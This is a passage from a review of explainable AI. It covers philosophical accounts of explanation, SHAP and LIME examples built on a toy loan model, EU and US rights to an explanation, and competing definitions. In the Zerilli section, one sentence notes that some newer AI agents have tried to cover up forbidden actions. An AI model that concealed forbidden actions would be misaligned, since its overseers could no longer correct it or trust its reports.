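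The list of weights can answer what-if questions, since someone could load it into a computer and try a different image, but that is just running the model again. If answering such questions is enough to explain an output, anyone who owns a model already has explanations of all its outputs, so people who demand explainable AI must want something else. Erasmus and colleagues agree, and think that many of these people are asking for explanations they can understand.

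*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly argues that a network's complete computational trace is a valid explanation but not a good one. The trace meets all four of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions for a mechanistic explanation, but it is highly complex and provides no general principles.

### Understanding shown by successful use

Páez would rather talk about "understandable AI" than argue over what counts as an explanation. He adopts the view of the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski that understanding something is the ability to work out what would happen if it were different. People can also show that they understand a system by repairing it, improving it or finding ways to exploit it. Researchers can test all these abilities.

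An account can give people such abilities without being strictly true. Páez therefore defends surrogates, simple models that imitate complex ones, as long as they are "true enough" for the user's purpose. He prefers a small decision tree to a list of important features because the tree shows how the features work together. A user can also follow a different branch to see what would have changed the output.

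One of Páez's examples is a set of short if-then lists for predicting strokes, which Letham and colleagues published in 2015. The lists were about as simple as the scoring systems doctors use, and they performed comparably to one complex method and not much worse than others. As he describes them, the lists predicted strokes directly and were trained on the same data as the complex models, so they are better evidence for using a simple model in the first place than for using one to explain a complex model.

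Páez is more sceptical of explanations that cover one case at a time. An applicant given a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan with £5,000 less debt", learns how to change the output but not why the change would work. He cites a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, in which counterfactuals did not help people identify the decisive factor in a system's advice or predict its advice in new situations. General rules helped with the first task but not the second, so the experiment only partly supports his preference for rules.

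Páez also argues that understanding need not meet the factivity condition, partly because there are many claims about what would have happened that we cannot check. This is often true in history or economics, but claims about a model are unusually easy to check because we can change the input and run the model. A user's explanation may contain falsehoods, but if her what-if answers are wrong, she has misunderstood the model. A test of successful use therefore still requires true answers, though the account people derive them from may be partly false.

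### Idealisation in science

Critics of post-hoc explanation sometimes compare it to rationalisation, the invention of good reasons for a decision after the fact. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it produces only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out their argument in three premises:

1. The explanation computes a different function from the original model.
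2. It does not match the original model perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably does not provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because successful scientific models have the same defects. The ideal gas law is

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. The more complicated van der Waals equation corrects for both. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 0 °C in 22.4 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1.00 atmosphere and the van der Waals equation gives 0.995. If we compress the gas to one litre, they give 22.4 and 19.8. The simpler law is false in both cases, but in the first it still shows very accurately how pressure depends on volume and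 temperature.

Fleisher also gives a more extreme example. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that have not. Biologists explain how this could have evolved with a model that falsely assumes bats interact in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. These assumptions remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

Philosophers call such deliberate misrepresentations idealisations. Fleisher describes three benefits that help distinguish them from mistakes. Idealisations make a model simple enough to understand, mark some factors as unimportant by setting them to zero, and focus attention on the pattern of interest. He argues that LIME's straight-line models do all three. For example, LIME considers only small changes to an applicant's record, and advice to raise income slightly is usually more practical than advice to change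 existing loans enormously.

An account can seem to have these benefits and still be seriously wrong. In Rudin's example, a model that uses race to imitate re-arrest predictions is simple, gives no weight to age or criminal history, and focuses on one pattern. But the original model uses age and criminal history, and not race. Fleisher allows for such cases by treating the three benefits as fallible evidence, to combine with evidence that the account predicts well. But the race model might predict well for ordinary defendants, so the evidence must also include predictions for altered records.

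Scientists have tested the ideal gas law by changing a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, so they know roughly when it becomes inaccurate. An analyst can similarly test a LIME explanation by changing the model's inputs and measuring the explanation's errors. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes a similar position, which it calls "bounded factivity". It argues that post-hoc methods can provide scientific knowledge without a full account of the model's mechanism, if empirical validation sets proper limits on their use.

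Fleisher admits that explanation methods often disagree and that some are easy to manipulate, so successful uses may currently be rare. His argument shows only that these methods can't be ruled out just because their explanations are partly false.

### When a simplification deceives

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also responds to Rudin's claim that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". She points out that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and aims to distinguish idealisations from deceptive explanations.

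Whether a simplified account misleads depends partly on what the reader already knows. A physicist who uses the ideal gas law knows that it ignores the attraction between real molecules. A loan applicant who sees no bar for rent on a chart cannot tell whether the model ignored her rent or the chart left out a small effect. The chart could therefore mislead her even if it doesn't mislead the analyst who made it.

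An explanation can deceive people even if nobody intends it to. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, argues that deceptive explanations can also result from technical limitations, people's cognitive biases and an organisation's priorities. For example, a bank could deceive applicants with a chart that its own staff believe.

Fleisher sets a stricter condition for explanations meant to justify a decision. If a bank tells an applicant that it rejected her because her income was too low, it must be true that her income drove the decision. This condition seems to allow a chart that is slightly wrong about how much her income mattered, but not one that shows income as the reason when the model never used it.

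### Explaining a decision by its reasons

Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people who want to know whether a decision was justified rarely need to know how it was computed. Suppose a council bans tall buildings. Learning that most of the members who voted wanted to protect nearby parks would be far more useful than seeing scans of their brains.

Zerilli proposes to explain a model's decisions in the same way. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can often predict a complex system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move, for example, is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. For a model that assesses prisoners for parole, a "belief" might be a learned rule such as

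if the seriousness of the offence is above 8 and the prisoner is over 21, then high risk

For Zerilli, the rule only has to be brief and predict the model's outputs well, including for new inputs. It can be inaccurate about the model's internal workings, and he does not claim that the model literally believes it. If the rule shows that the model relies on a prisoner's ethnic background, the prisoner already has grounds to challenge the decision.

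Zerilli defends this standard partly by comparing models with people. We accept a judge's stated reasons without examining the judge's brain, which is at least as complex as these models. He concludes that a model's explanations need only predict its decisions as well as people's explanations predict theirs.

A weakness of the comparison is that we can run experiments on a model that we cannot run on a council. Nobody can repeat the vote with only the parks removed from consideration, but a bank can rerun its model with one entry changed. It is reasonable to expect more from an explanation when better evidence is so easy to get.

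Zerilli discusses Rudin's example of a re-arrest model that uses only age and criminal history, but whose scores are explained by citing race. He agrees that this explanation would be somewhat misleading, but considers it valuable if it predicts the risk scores accurately. It could be valuable to someone studying inequality, but a defendant who challenged the model for using race would be challenging something it does not do.

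Zerilli accepts that some situations require a deeper explanation. Engineers need one to repair a malfunction, and a reviewer may need one if the model relies on a surprising correlation, such as that between asthma and survival from pneumonia. He also limits his argument to supervised models, which he considers too simple to have deceptive motives. The argument would be harder to apply to newer AI agents, some of which have tried to cover up forbidden actions.

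### Matching everything observed so far

In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) borrow a different standard from van Fraassen. His constructive empiricism holds that a scientific theory must fit everything we can observe, but need not be true about what we cannot observe. Müller and colleagues apply this to surrogates, which must reproduce every recorded output of the original model. They do not claim that a surrogate shows the model's true reasoning. If a new observation conflicts with the surrogate, its maintainers must update it by a documented procedure.

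They tested the idea on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three age classes from seven measurements. For each animal, they used LIME to select the measurements that mattered most, up to three. Their algorithm then built rules of the form "if these measurements fall within these ranges, the network predicts this class". When a new animal fell outside all the relevant ranges, the algorithm widened an existing rule or added one. When a rule gave the wrong class, the algorithm removed it and reassigned its cases. If two animals had identical selected measurements but different predicted classes, the algorithm allowed one more measurement and started again.

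The network was only 64% accurate on validation data, and the surrogate had to copy its mistakes too. This is appropriate if the aim is to describe the network rather than the snails.

Matching past observations is a weak requirement by itself, because an algorithm could meet it by giving almost every animal its own rule, in effect listing past cases. Müller and colleagues recognise that several surrogates can match all the observations while using different logic. They would choose between them on practical grounds, such as simplicity, and collect more kinds of measurement to narrow the choice.

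The surrogate's value therefore depends on which observations people collect. If debt and rent were equal in every record the bank had, "score = 2 × rent" would match all the scores, and the bank could prove it wrong only by finding a record in which debt and rent differed.

Van Fraassen's caution about the unobservable also seems less necessary here, because the bank can inspect its model's weights and record what each internal unit does. An outside auditor who can see only inputs and outputs has more reason to avoid claims about the model's inner workings.

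### One loan decision

Applying these positions to a single SHAP plot makes their differences clearer. The bank's model scores applicants by doubling their debt, so an applicant with a debt of 1 and a rent of 1 scores 2, while the average score is 0. Marginal SHAP gives debt a bar of 2 and rent no bar, while conditional SHAP gives debt 1.2 and rent 0.8.

A reader might easily turn the second plot into a rule:

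score = 1.2 × debt + 0.8 × rent

Among the bank's ordinary applicants, this rule's predictions correlate at 0.97 with the true scores. But if a clerk changes the applicant's rent entry to −1, the rule predicts a score of 0.4, while the model still gives her 2.

| Position | Plot with debt 2, rent 0 | Plot with debt 1.2, rent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasmus and colleagues | A simpler version of the full derivation for this case | Not a version of that derivation, since it also depends on how debt and rent correlate among applicants |
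| Páez | Useful if she can then predict the effect of changes, though a general rule would be better | Fails if she uses it to predict the effect of a new rent entry |
| Fleisher | Provides some understanding, because it leaves out an entry that makes no difference | A distortion, because it highlights an entry that makes no difference |
| Sullivan | No deception about which entry mattered | Deceptive if the bank presents the bars as the model's reasons |
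| Zerilli | Acceptable, since it is brief and predicts well | Acceptable if ordinary applicants are the test, but not if altered records count |
| Müller and colleagues | Agrees with the surrogate "2 × debt", which matches every record | The rule fails, because it does not match every record |

The first plot does well because the model is so simple. Suppose instead that the model multiplies debt by rent, and that the two are independent among applicants. Marginal SHAP then gives each feature a bar of 0.5 for the same applicant, just as it would if the model averaged the two, so a reader might infer the rule

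score = ½ × debt + ½ × rent

Across all applicants, this rule's predictions are uncorrelated with the true scores. The rule also mispredicts small changes, since raising the applicant's debt by 0.1 raises her score by 0.1, but the rule predicts a rise of 0.05. A straight line fitted very close to her record, as LIME would fit it, correctly predicts 0.1, although it misdescribes the model as a whole. Both bars in the SHAP plot are correct Shapley values, so requiring the plot to be true would not prevent the reader's mistake.

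## What kind of explanation does the law require?

EU and US law can both require a lender to give reasons when it refuses someone credit. Legislators, regulators and judges have given different answers about what an explanation must contain and whether the recipient must be able to understand it.

### A right to the "logic involved"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

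Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation until the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose the logic involved, but the agency argued that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this information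 did not enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to the Vienna Administrative Court. That court saw clear signs that the agency's account was false, because the information sent to CK suggested her credit standing was very good. The court's expert thought the agency should disclose the data it used, the formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

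Article 22 can apply to a credit agency even though the phone operator made the final decision. The Court of Justice had already ruled in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The organisation must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form.

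An organisation does not meet this requirement by sending someone a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. Nor can it excuse itself by saying its system is too complicated to explain. Erasmus and colleagues would count a full derivation as an explanation even if hardly anyone could follow it, but a company that supplied only that derivation would not meet its duty under the GDPR.

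The words "actually applied" also exclude an account that is clear but false. The Court requires an explanation to be both faithful, in Rudin's sense, and clear, as DARPA wanted. It accepts that an organisation need not disclose the full algorithm, so some simplification must be lawful. The judgment does not specify how inaccurate a simplification may be. Presumably a bank may leave out minor influences on a score but may not cite a factor that had no influence. This is close to Fleisher's condition for explanations that justify a decision.

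The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it a sufficient explanation to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Suppose the bank in the loan example refuses anyone with a score above 1. An applicant with a debt entry of 1 scores 2, so the bank could tell her that it would have accepted her with a debt entry of 0.5 or less, and that no change to her rent entry would have mattered.

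The Court referred to changes in the data, so the bank can answer by rerunning its model on altered records. But the Court said only that a national court "could" accept such an answer. It also required that people be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. A single statement about debt might not meet this requirement if the model also used ten other features.

These rules may change. The EU was still negotiating proposed amendments to the GDPR in summer 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

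### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

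The systems concerned are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except safety components of critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, marking students' work, pricing life and health insurance, and examining asylum applications. It excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

In a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) describe Article 86 as the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. The European Parliament added it late in the legislative process. Its drafters deliberately made it broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. Many lawyers thought Article 22 did not apply if a human reviewed each case, even if the reviewer tended to defer to the machine. The *SCHUFA* ruling has since removed much of the need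 for a separate right. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 must still add something, and that it covers any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the decision.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR right does. A person refused by a fully automated system would therefore use the GDPR, and Article 86 would matter mainly when an employee makes the decision with a model's help.

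BEUC also argues that the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should carry over to Article 86, because both provisions use the word "meaningful" and both help people exercise other rights. The argument is plausible, but the judgment interprets only the GDPR. BEUC goes further and wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased training data or a lack of human oversight, but a graph of a model's inputs and outputs could not show whether anyone had supervised the model.

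The thing to be explained is also different, because an organisation's decision includes what its staff did with the model's output. If a loan officer refused an applicant with a good score because a document was missing, even a perfect explanation of the score would not explain the refusal.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. The amendment did not change the general date, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the requirements for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027.

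Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the Act's text, does not show Article 86 as postponed. Read by itself, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed until December 2027.

Another provision supports the later date. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act generally applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if the systems' designs change significantly after that date. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they do not change their systems. The GDPR right already applies, but someone refused a loan in December 2026 therefore probably cannot yet rely on Article 86, although this is an inference from the text and is not settled.

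### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires a narrower explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, either in its notice or when the applicant asks. It may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and indicates that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

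The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence", for example, without saying that she had lived at her address for too short a time. A notice can be lawful without answering any what-if questions, so US law requires less than Woodward's theory of explanation.

Lenders that use complex models often choose the reasons by feature attribution. They calculate a score, such as a SHAP value, for each feature, rank the features that counted most against the applicant, and translate the top few into standard phrases. The commentary does not prescribe a method, but it describes two acceptable ones for scoring systems. Both find the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with either all applicants or those who only just passed.

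The choice can change the main reason. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.5, where

risk = 2 × debt + missed payments

and both features are standardised. An applicant has a debt of 1 and a missed-payments value of 1.5, so her risk is 3.5. Applicants who only just passed have an average debt of 0.5 and an average missed-payments value of −0.5.

| Comparison group | Extra risk from debt | Extra risk from missed payments |
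|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 | 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 |

Debt is the main reason in the first comparison and missed payments in the second. Marginal SHAP gives the same figures for a formula like this one if the lender uses the same comparison group to fill in unknown entries. The lender would probably list both features when there are only two, but if there were fifty, the choice of group could determine which four reasons the applicant sees.

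The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that these duties apply equally when lenders use complex algorithms. In the first, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximations are accurate. In the second, it told lenders not to pick a vague reason from a sample form when the true reason was more specific. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

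### Testing four kinds of explanation

The table applies each rule to four things a bank might send a rejected applicant. "Settled" means a court or the official text addresses the point directly, and "inferred" means the answer follows from the wording but could be wrong.

| What the bank sends | GDPR | Article 86, once it applies | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot of score against rent, which the model ignores | No, because it does not describe the procedure applied (inferred) | No, because rent was not an element of the decision (inferred) | No, because reasons must be factors the lender considered or scored (settled) |
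| Ranking of features by marginal SHAP | Perhaps as part of an explanation in plain words (inferred) | Perhaps, together with an account of what staff did with the score (inferred) | Probably, if the lender checks it and turns it into specific reasons (inferred) |
| Statement of how different data would have changed the result | A national court could accept it (settled), though not necessarily in every case | Perhaps, together with an account of the system's role (inferred) | Only if it covers all the principal reasons (inferred) |
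| Full list of weights | No, not by itself (settled) | No, because it would not be clear (inferred) | No, because it does not pick out the principal reasons (inferred) |

A SHAP ranking thus fits US law better than EU law. It identifies factors, as Regulation B requires, but does not necessarily show how changing them would affect the result. A lender that relied on conditional SHAP might also give a false reason by naming a feature the model never used.

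A statement of how different data would have changed the decision can omit a principal reason for it. In the example with missed payments, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that it would have accepted her with a debt of −0.5. That may help her more than a ranking, but it leaves out her missed payments, which were also a principal reason.

### Who can check the explanation?

An applicant who receives any of these documents usually cannot run the model to check whether the explanation is true. As a partial solution, the Vienna court's expert had proposed that the agency give CK a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could see whether its account was consistent. But such a list could reveal other people's personal data, and the agency considered its method a trade secret.

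The Court of Justice ruled that an organisation in this position must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A judge or regulator may therefore be able to examine a formula that the applicant never sees and compare it with the explanation she received.

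## What should "explainability" mean?

The Court of Justice could work out what an explanation must contain from its purpose, which is to help people contest a decision. Researchers have no such shared purpose, and most of their papers never define "explanation".

### Many methods and few definitions

Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. While 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% included a user study.

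A language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22, an error rate of 12%. Errors at that rate could greatly change a figure as small as 11%, but even if every error was a missed definition, the true share would be only 23%.

Without definitions, researchers can't easily settle disputes. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this is partly why the argument about attention went on for so long. Common tests of faithfulness measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another, and both sides can cite evidence.

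### Does an explanation have to give causes?

The most ambitious definition comes from Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*. Many researchers blame the field's disagreements on the lack of a correct answer to compare explanations with. Karimi replies that there is one, namely the true causal model of whatever system the question is about, and sorts the field's questions into three pairs:

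- *Data*: What explains how the data are distributed? What underlying factors generate them?
- *Model*: How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work?
- *Decision*: Why did the model make this decision? Why would the decision have differed with another input?

These pairs correspond to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which rises from observing, to intervening, to working out what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Researchers can use a structural causal model to answer questions at all three levels. The model has an equation that relates each variable to its causes, and probabilities for the background factors that the equations don't explain.

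Suppose that high rents drive the bank's applicants into debt:

debt = 0.8 × rent + other reasons for borrowing

score = 2 × debt

An applicant with a debt of 1 and a rent of 1 asks what her score would have been if she had always paid an average rent. Her rent accounts for 0.8 of her debt, so her other reasons for borrowing account for the remaining 0.2. If we set her rent to 0, which is the average, and keep the 0.2, her debt would have been 0.2 and her score 0.4.

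If the cost of living is a confounder instead, changing her rent alone would have left her score at 2, but the bank's records could look the same in either case. Her question therefore can't be answered without a causal assumption, which is the best argument for Karimi's view.

Karimi also offers two theorems. One states that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions accurately and completely. The other states that it is necessary, because any model with a wrong equation, or wrong probabilities for the background factors, will get at least one question wrong.

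Both results follow almost immediately from the paper's definitions. An answer counts as "accurate and complete" only if it matches the true causal model's answer exactly, so the true model is automatically sufficient. The proof of necessity assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. A wrong model must therefore answer at least one question differently from the true model, and the definition counts that difference as an error. Someone who doubts that complete explanations must be causal will reject the definition, and the theorems give them no reason to accept it.

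Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, which statisticians rarely know but still try to approximate. Such an ideal can be useful, but the theorems then describe a goal, and the reasons to adopt it have to come from examples like the applicant's rent.

The necessity theorem also concerns all six questions together, but most people want to answer only one. A clerk who wants to know how the score responds to the debt entry needs only "score = 2 × debt", even if the clerk is completely wrong about why people borrow.

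For other purposes, the true causal model is too detailed. In a trained network it includes every operation, and Karimi accepts that nobody can follow billions of them. Even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would have to be translated into concepts people use. Karimi also concedes that correlation-based explanations may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

### Summaries and guarantees

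Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, do not require causes. A statistic reduces something complicated to something simple, as an average reduces a million incomes to one number. They point out that explanation methods do the same to a model:

(model, distribution of the data, case in question) → a few numbers

SHAP values and LIME coefficients fit this description, but so do a model's error rate and most measures of fairness. Bordt and colleagues therefore ask whether a statistic has an interpretation, meaning that it captures some intuitive idea and its relation to that idea is clear. They think it is unhelpful to ask whether the statistic is an "explanation".

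Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an intuitive idea, but there are good ways to argue that it does. In the 1930s, logicians proposed several very different definitions of what a step-by-step procedure can compute, and these turned out to be equivalent, which suggested that they had all captured the same idea. Another way to argue is to list the properties that any good definition should have and show that only one definition has them all.

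Counterfactual explanations have an interpretation, because they show what would need to change to get a different prediction. Bordt and colleagues argue that feature attributions lack one. Attribution methods are all meant to find the important features, but they often disagree, so they cannot all be measuring the same kind of importance.

Marginal and conditional SHAP give the applicant's rent values of 0 and 0.8 respectively, although both follow Shapley's rule. Defenders of SHAP could reply that this rule is the only one with a certain list of desirable properties, but those properties don't determine which version to use. Both values have a precise meaning in terms of expected scores, whereas the claim that SHAP finds the "important" features lacks a clear interpretation.

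Bordt and colleagues expect explanations, like other statistics, to be useful mainly to people with training. Even scientists misread the p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect. Many take it for the probability that there is no effect. The main rival view is that a model's explanations should resemble the reasons people give for their own behaviour. Bordt and colleagues consider the resemblance superficial and doubt that any single statistic could capture an idea as broad as trust.

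The obvious objection to Bordt and colleagues' standard is that it is too permissive. The plot of scores against rent has a clear interpretation, since it shows the average score of applicants who pay each rent, but an applicant cannot learn from it what would change her score. Bordt and colleagues can accept this, because they want every statistic to come with a list of the questions it can and cannot be used to answer.

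Marques-Silva and Huang set a much stricter standard in *Explainability is Not a Game*. They want explanations with a logical guarantee. Let *f* be the model and *v* the applicant's record. A set of entries S is an "abductive explanation" of her result if

f(x) = f(v) for every possible record x that agrees with v on S

and if removing any entry from S would destroy the guarantee. A "contrastive explanation" is a set of entries that could change the result if they changed, again with nothing superfluous.

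For example, suppose that a bank refuses everyone who has

high debt AND (a missed payment OR a short time in their job)

and that one applicant has all three, as well as a high rent. There are two abductive explanations for her refusal:

- high debt and a missed payment
- high debt and a short time in her job

There are also two contrastive explanations:

- high debt
- a missed payment and a short time in her job

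The abductive explanations show the loan applicant what was enough to get her refused. The contrastive ones show that she could have got the loan with less debt, or with both a clean payment record and more time in her job. High rent appears in none of the explanations, so it is irrelevant to her result.

Marques-Silva and Huang use a similarly small case to criticise SHAP. A college's model predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up:

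| Student | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not honours, urban household | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Not honours, non-urban household | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The model predicts one activity for an honours student in the sciences from an urban household. The only abductive explanation is that she is an honours student. But if all 12 combinations are equally likely, SHAP gives her honours status a value of 0, her urban household 0.08 and her field of study −0.50.

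Honours status gets a SHAP value of zero because SHAP averages its effect over the different orders in which we could learn the student's features, and here the rises and falls cancel exactly. If we know nothing else about the student, learning that she has honours status lowers the expected prediction from the average of about 1.42 to 1. If we already know that she studies science, it raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1. Changing the 7 to 3 and the 4 to 2 would make honours status the most important feature, although neither number concerns honours students.

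Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that SHAP scores are misleading. The scores do mislead a reader who takes zero to mean "irrelevant". But SHAP divides up the difference between the model's prediction for a student and its average prediction, so the scores have to depend on what the model predicts for other students. An abductive explanation instead shows what guarantees the student's result.

Finding sets with this guarantee can take a great deal of computation, as Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge, and the sets may be too large to read. If a model refuses anyone with at least 51 of 101 warning signs, an applicant who has all 101 gets more than 10²⁹ abductive explanations, each with 51 entries. The guarantee must also hold for every possible record, including records of people who could not exist.

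### Listeners and tasks

A proof can be correct without helping the person who asked for an explanation. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He loosely defines explainable AI as an agent revealing the underlying causes of its own or another agent's decisions, and he considers it a problem of interaction between people and machines. He draws four main conclusions:

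- People ask why one thing happened instead of another.
- They expect one or two causes, not a complete list.
- Statistical generalisations do not satisfy them without an underlying causal explanation.
- Explaining is a social exchange, in which the explainer takes account of what the listener believes.

If an applicant asks why the bank refused her and accepted her neighbour, a good answer mentions her larger debt and leaves out their incomes, which are the same. Miller warns that the experts who build a model are poor judges of whether such an answer would help an ordinary person.

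Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, base their definition on counterfactual explanations, but argue that a good explanation also depends on how far the listener already believes each fact it could include. Someone who knows how much she owes may need to hear how heavily the model counts debt, while someone who knows how heavily it counts debt may need to hear that the bank has an old loan on file. Mahon and colleagues use their definition to argue that the outputs of large language models are especially hard to explain well.

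A definition based on the listener is inadequate if a false explanation can satisfy people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the better an explanation convinced people that a language model's answer was right, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. The exception was one format that people called helpful in 72.4% of cases, and in those cases they judged the answers more accurately than with any other format they found helpful. An explanation can therefore be helpful and also lead to accurate judgements, but researchers have to measure both. Miller can accept this, since he also thinks an explanation's truth matters.

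Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to define explainability by what an explanation is for, such as debugging or auditing, and to test whether it serves that purpose. Faithfulness alone isn't enough, because a heat map of a mammogram might correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist has already found without helping her decide what to do about it.

Their checklist for papers asks for

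1. a precise definition of the aim;
2. claims that an experiment could refute;
3. a test of faithfulness that suits the aim;
4. a concrete use;
5. an evaluation with the intended users.

Research on counterfactual explanations meets the first condition, because it looks for the smallest feasible change that would alter a prediction. Research on "human-understandable concepts" often fails it, because nobody has specified what a concept is.

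One objection is that definitions could come later, since deep learning also worked before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep-learning researchers could see their models become more accurate, while explainability researchers have no comparable sign of progress.

A harder objection to answer is that usefulness does not distinguish explanations from other kinds of help. A warning light that came on whenever a model was likely to be wrong could improve people's decisions without explaining anything. Moshkovitz and colleagues normally require faithfulness, which would exclude the light. But they make an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on an output, and the light would suit those users well. Their proposal therefore works better as a test of whether an explanation is good enough for a job than as a definition of explanation.

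### Doing without separate explanations

Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly, at least for high-stakes decisions. Her main argument is that a separate explanation cannot match a black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user will not know which.

An explanation may also be too incomplete to count as a reason. Afroogh and colleagues recount Rudin's example of a method that produced almost identical heat maps to show why a photograph of a dog might be a "husky" and why it might be a "flute".

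The tiny loan network, which adds debt + rent to debt − rent, supports Rudin's main argument. The formula "double the debt" matches every output and is much easier to understand, but a bank that knows this formula has no reason to keep the network. An auditor, however, has to explain the model the bank uses, even if the bank should have used a simpler one.

Rudin's proposal would have a serious drawback if readable models were much less accurate, but she disputes that they generally are. Páez discusses short rule lists for predicting strokes that performed nearly as well as more complex methods, which supports Rudin's view. For language models, however, Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, accept that nobody knows how to build a readable one and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

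A readable model also leaves some questions open. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a generalised additive model, whose curves show whether it rates pneumonia patients as high-risk and how its prediction would change if an input changed. The curves do not show whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use. To find out, researchers need other statistics, such as fairness measures.

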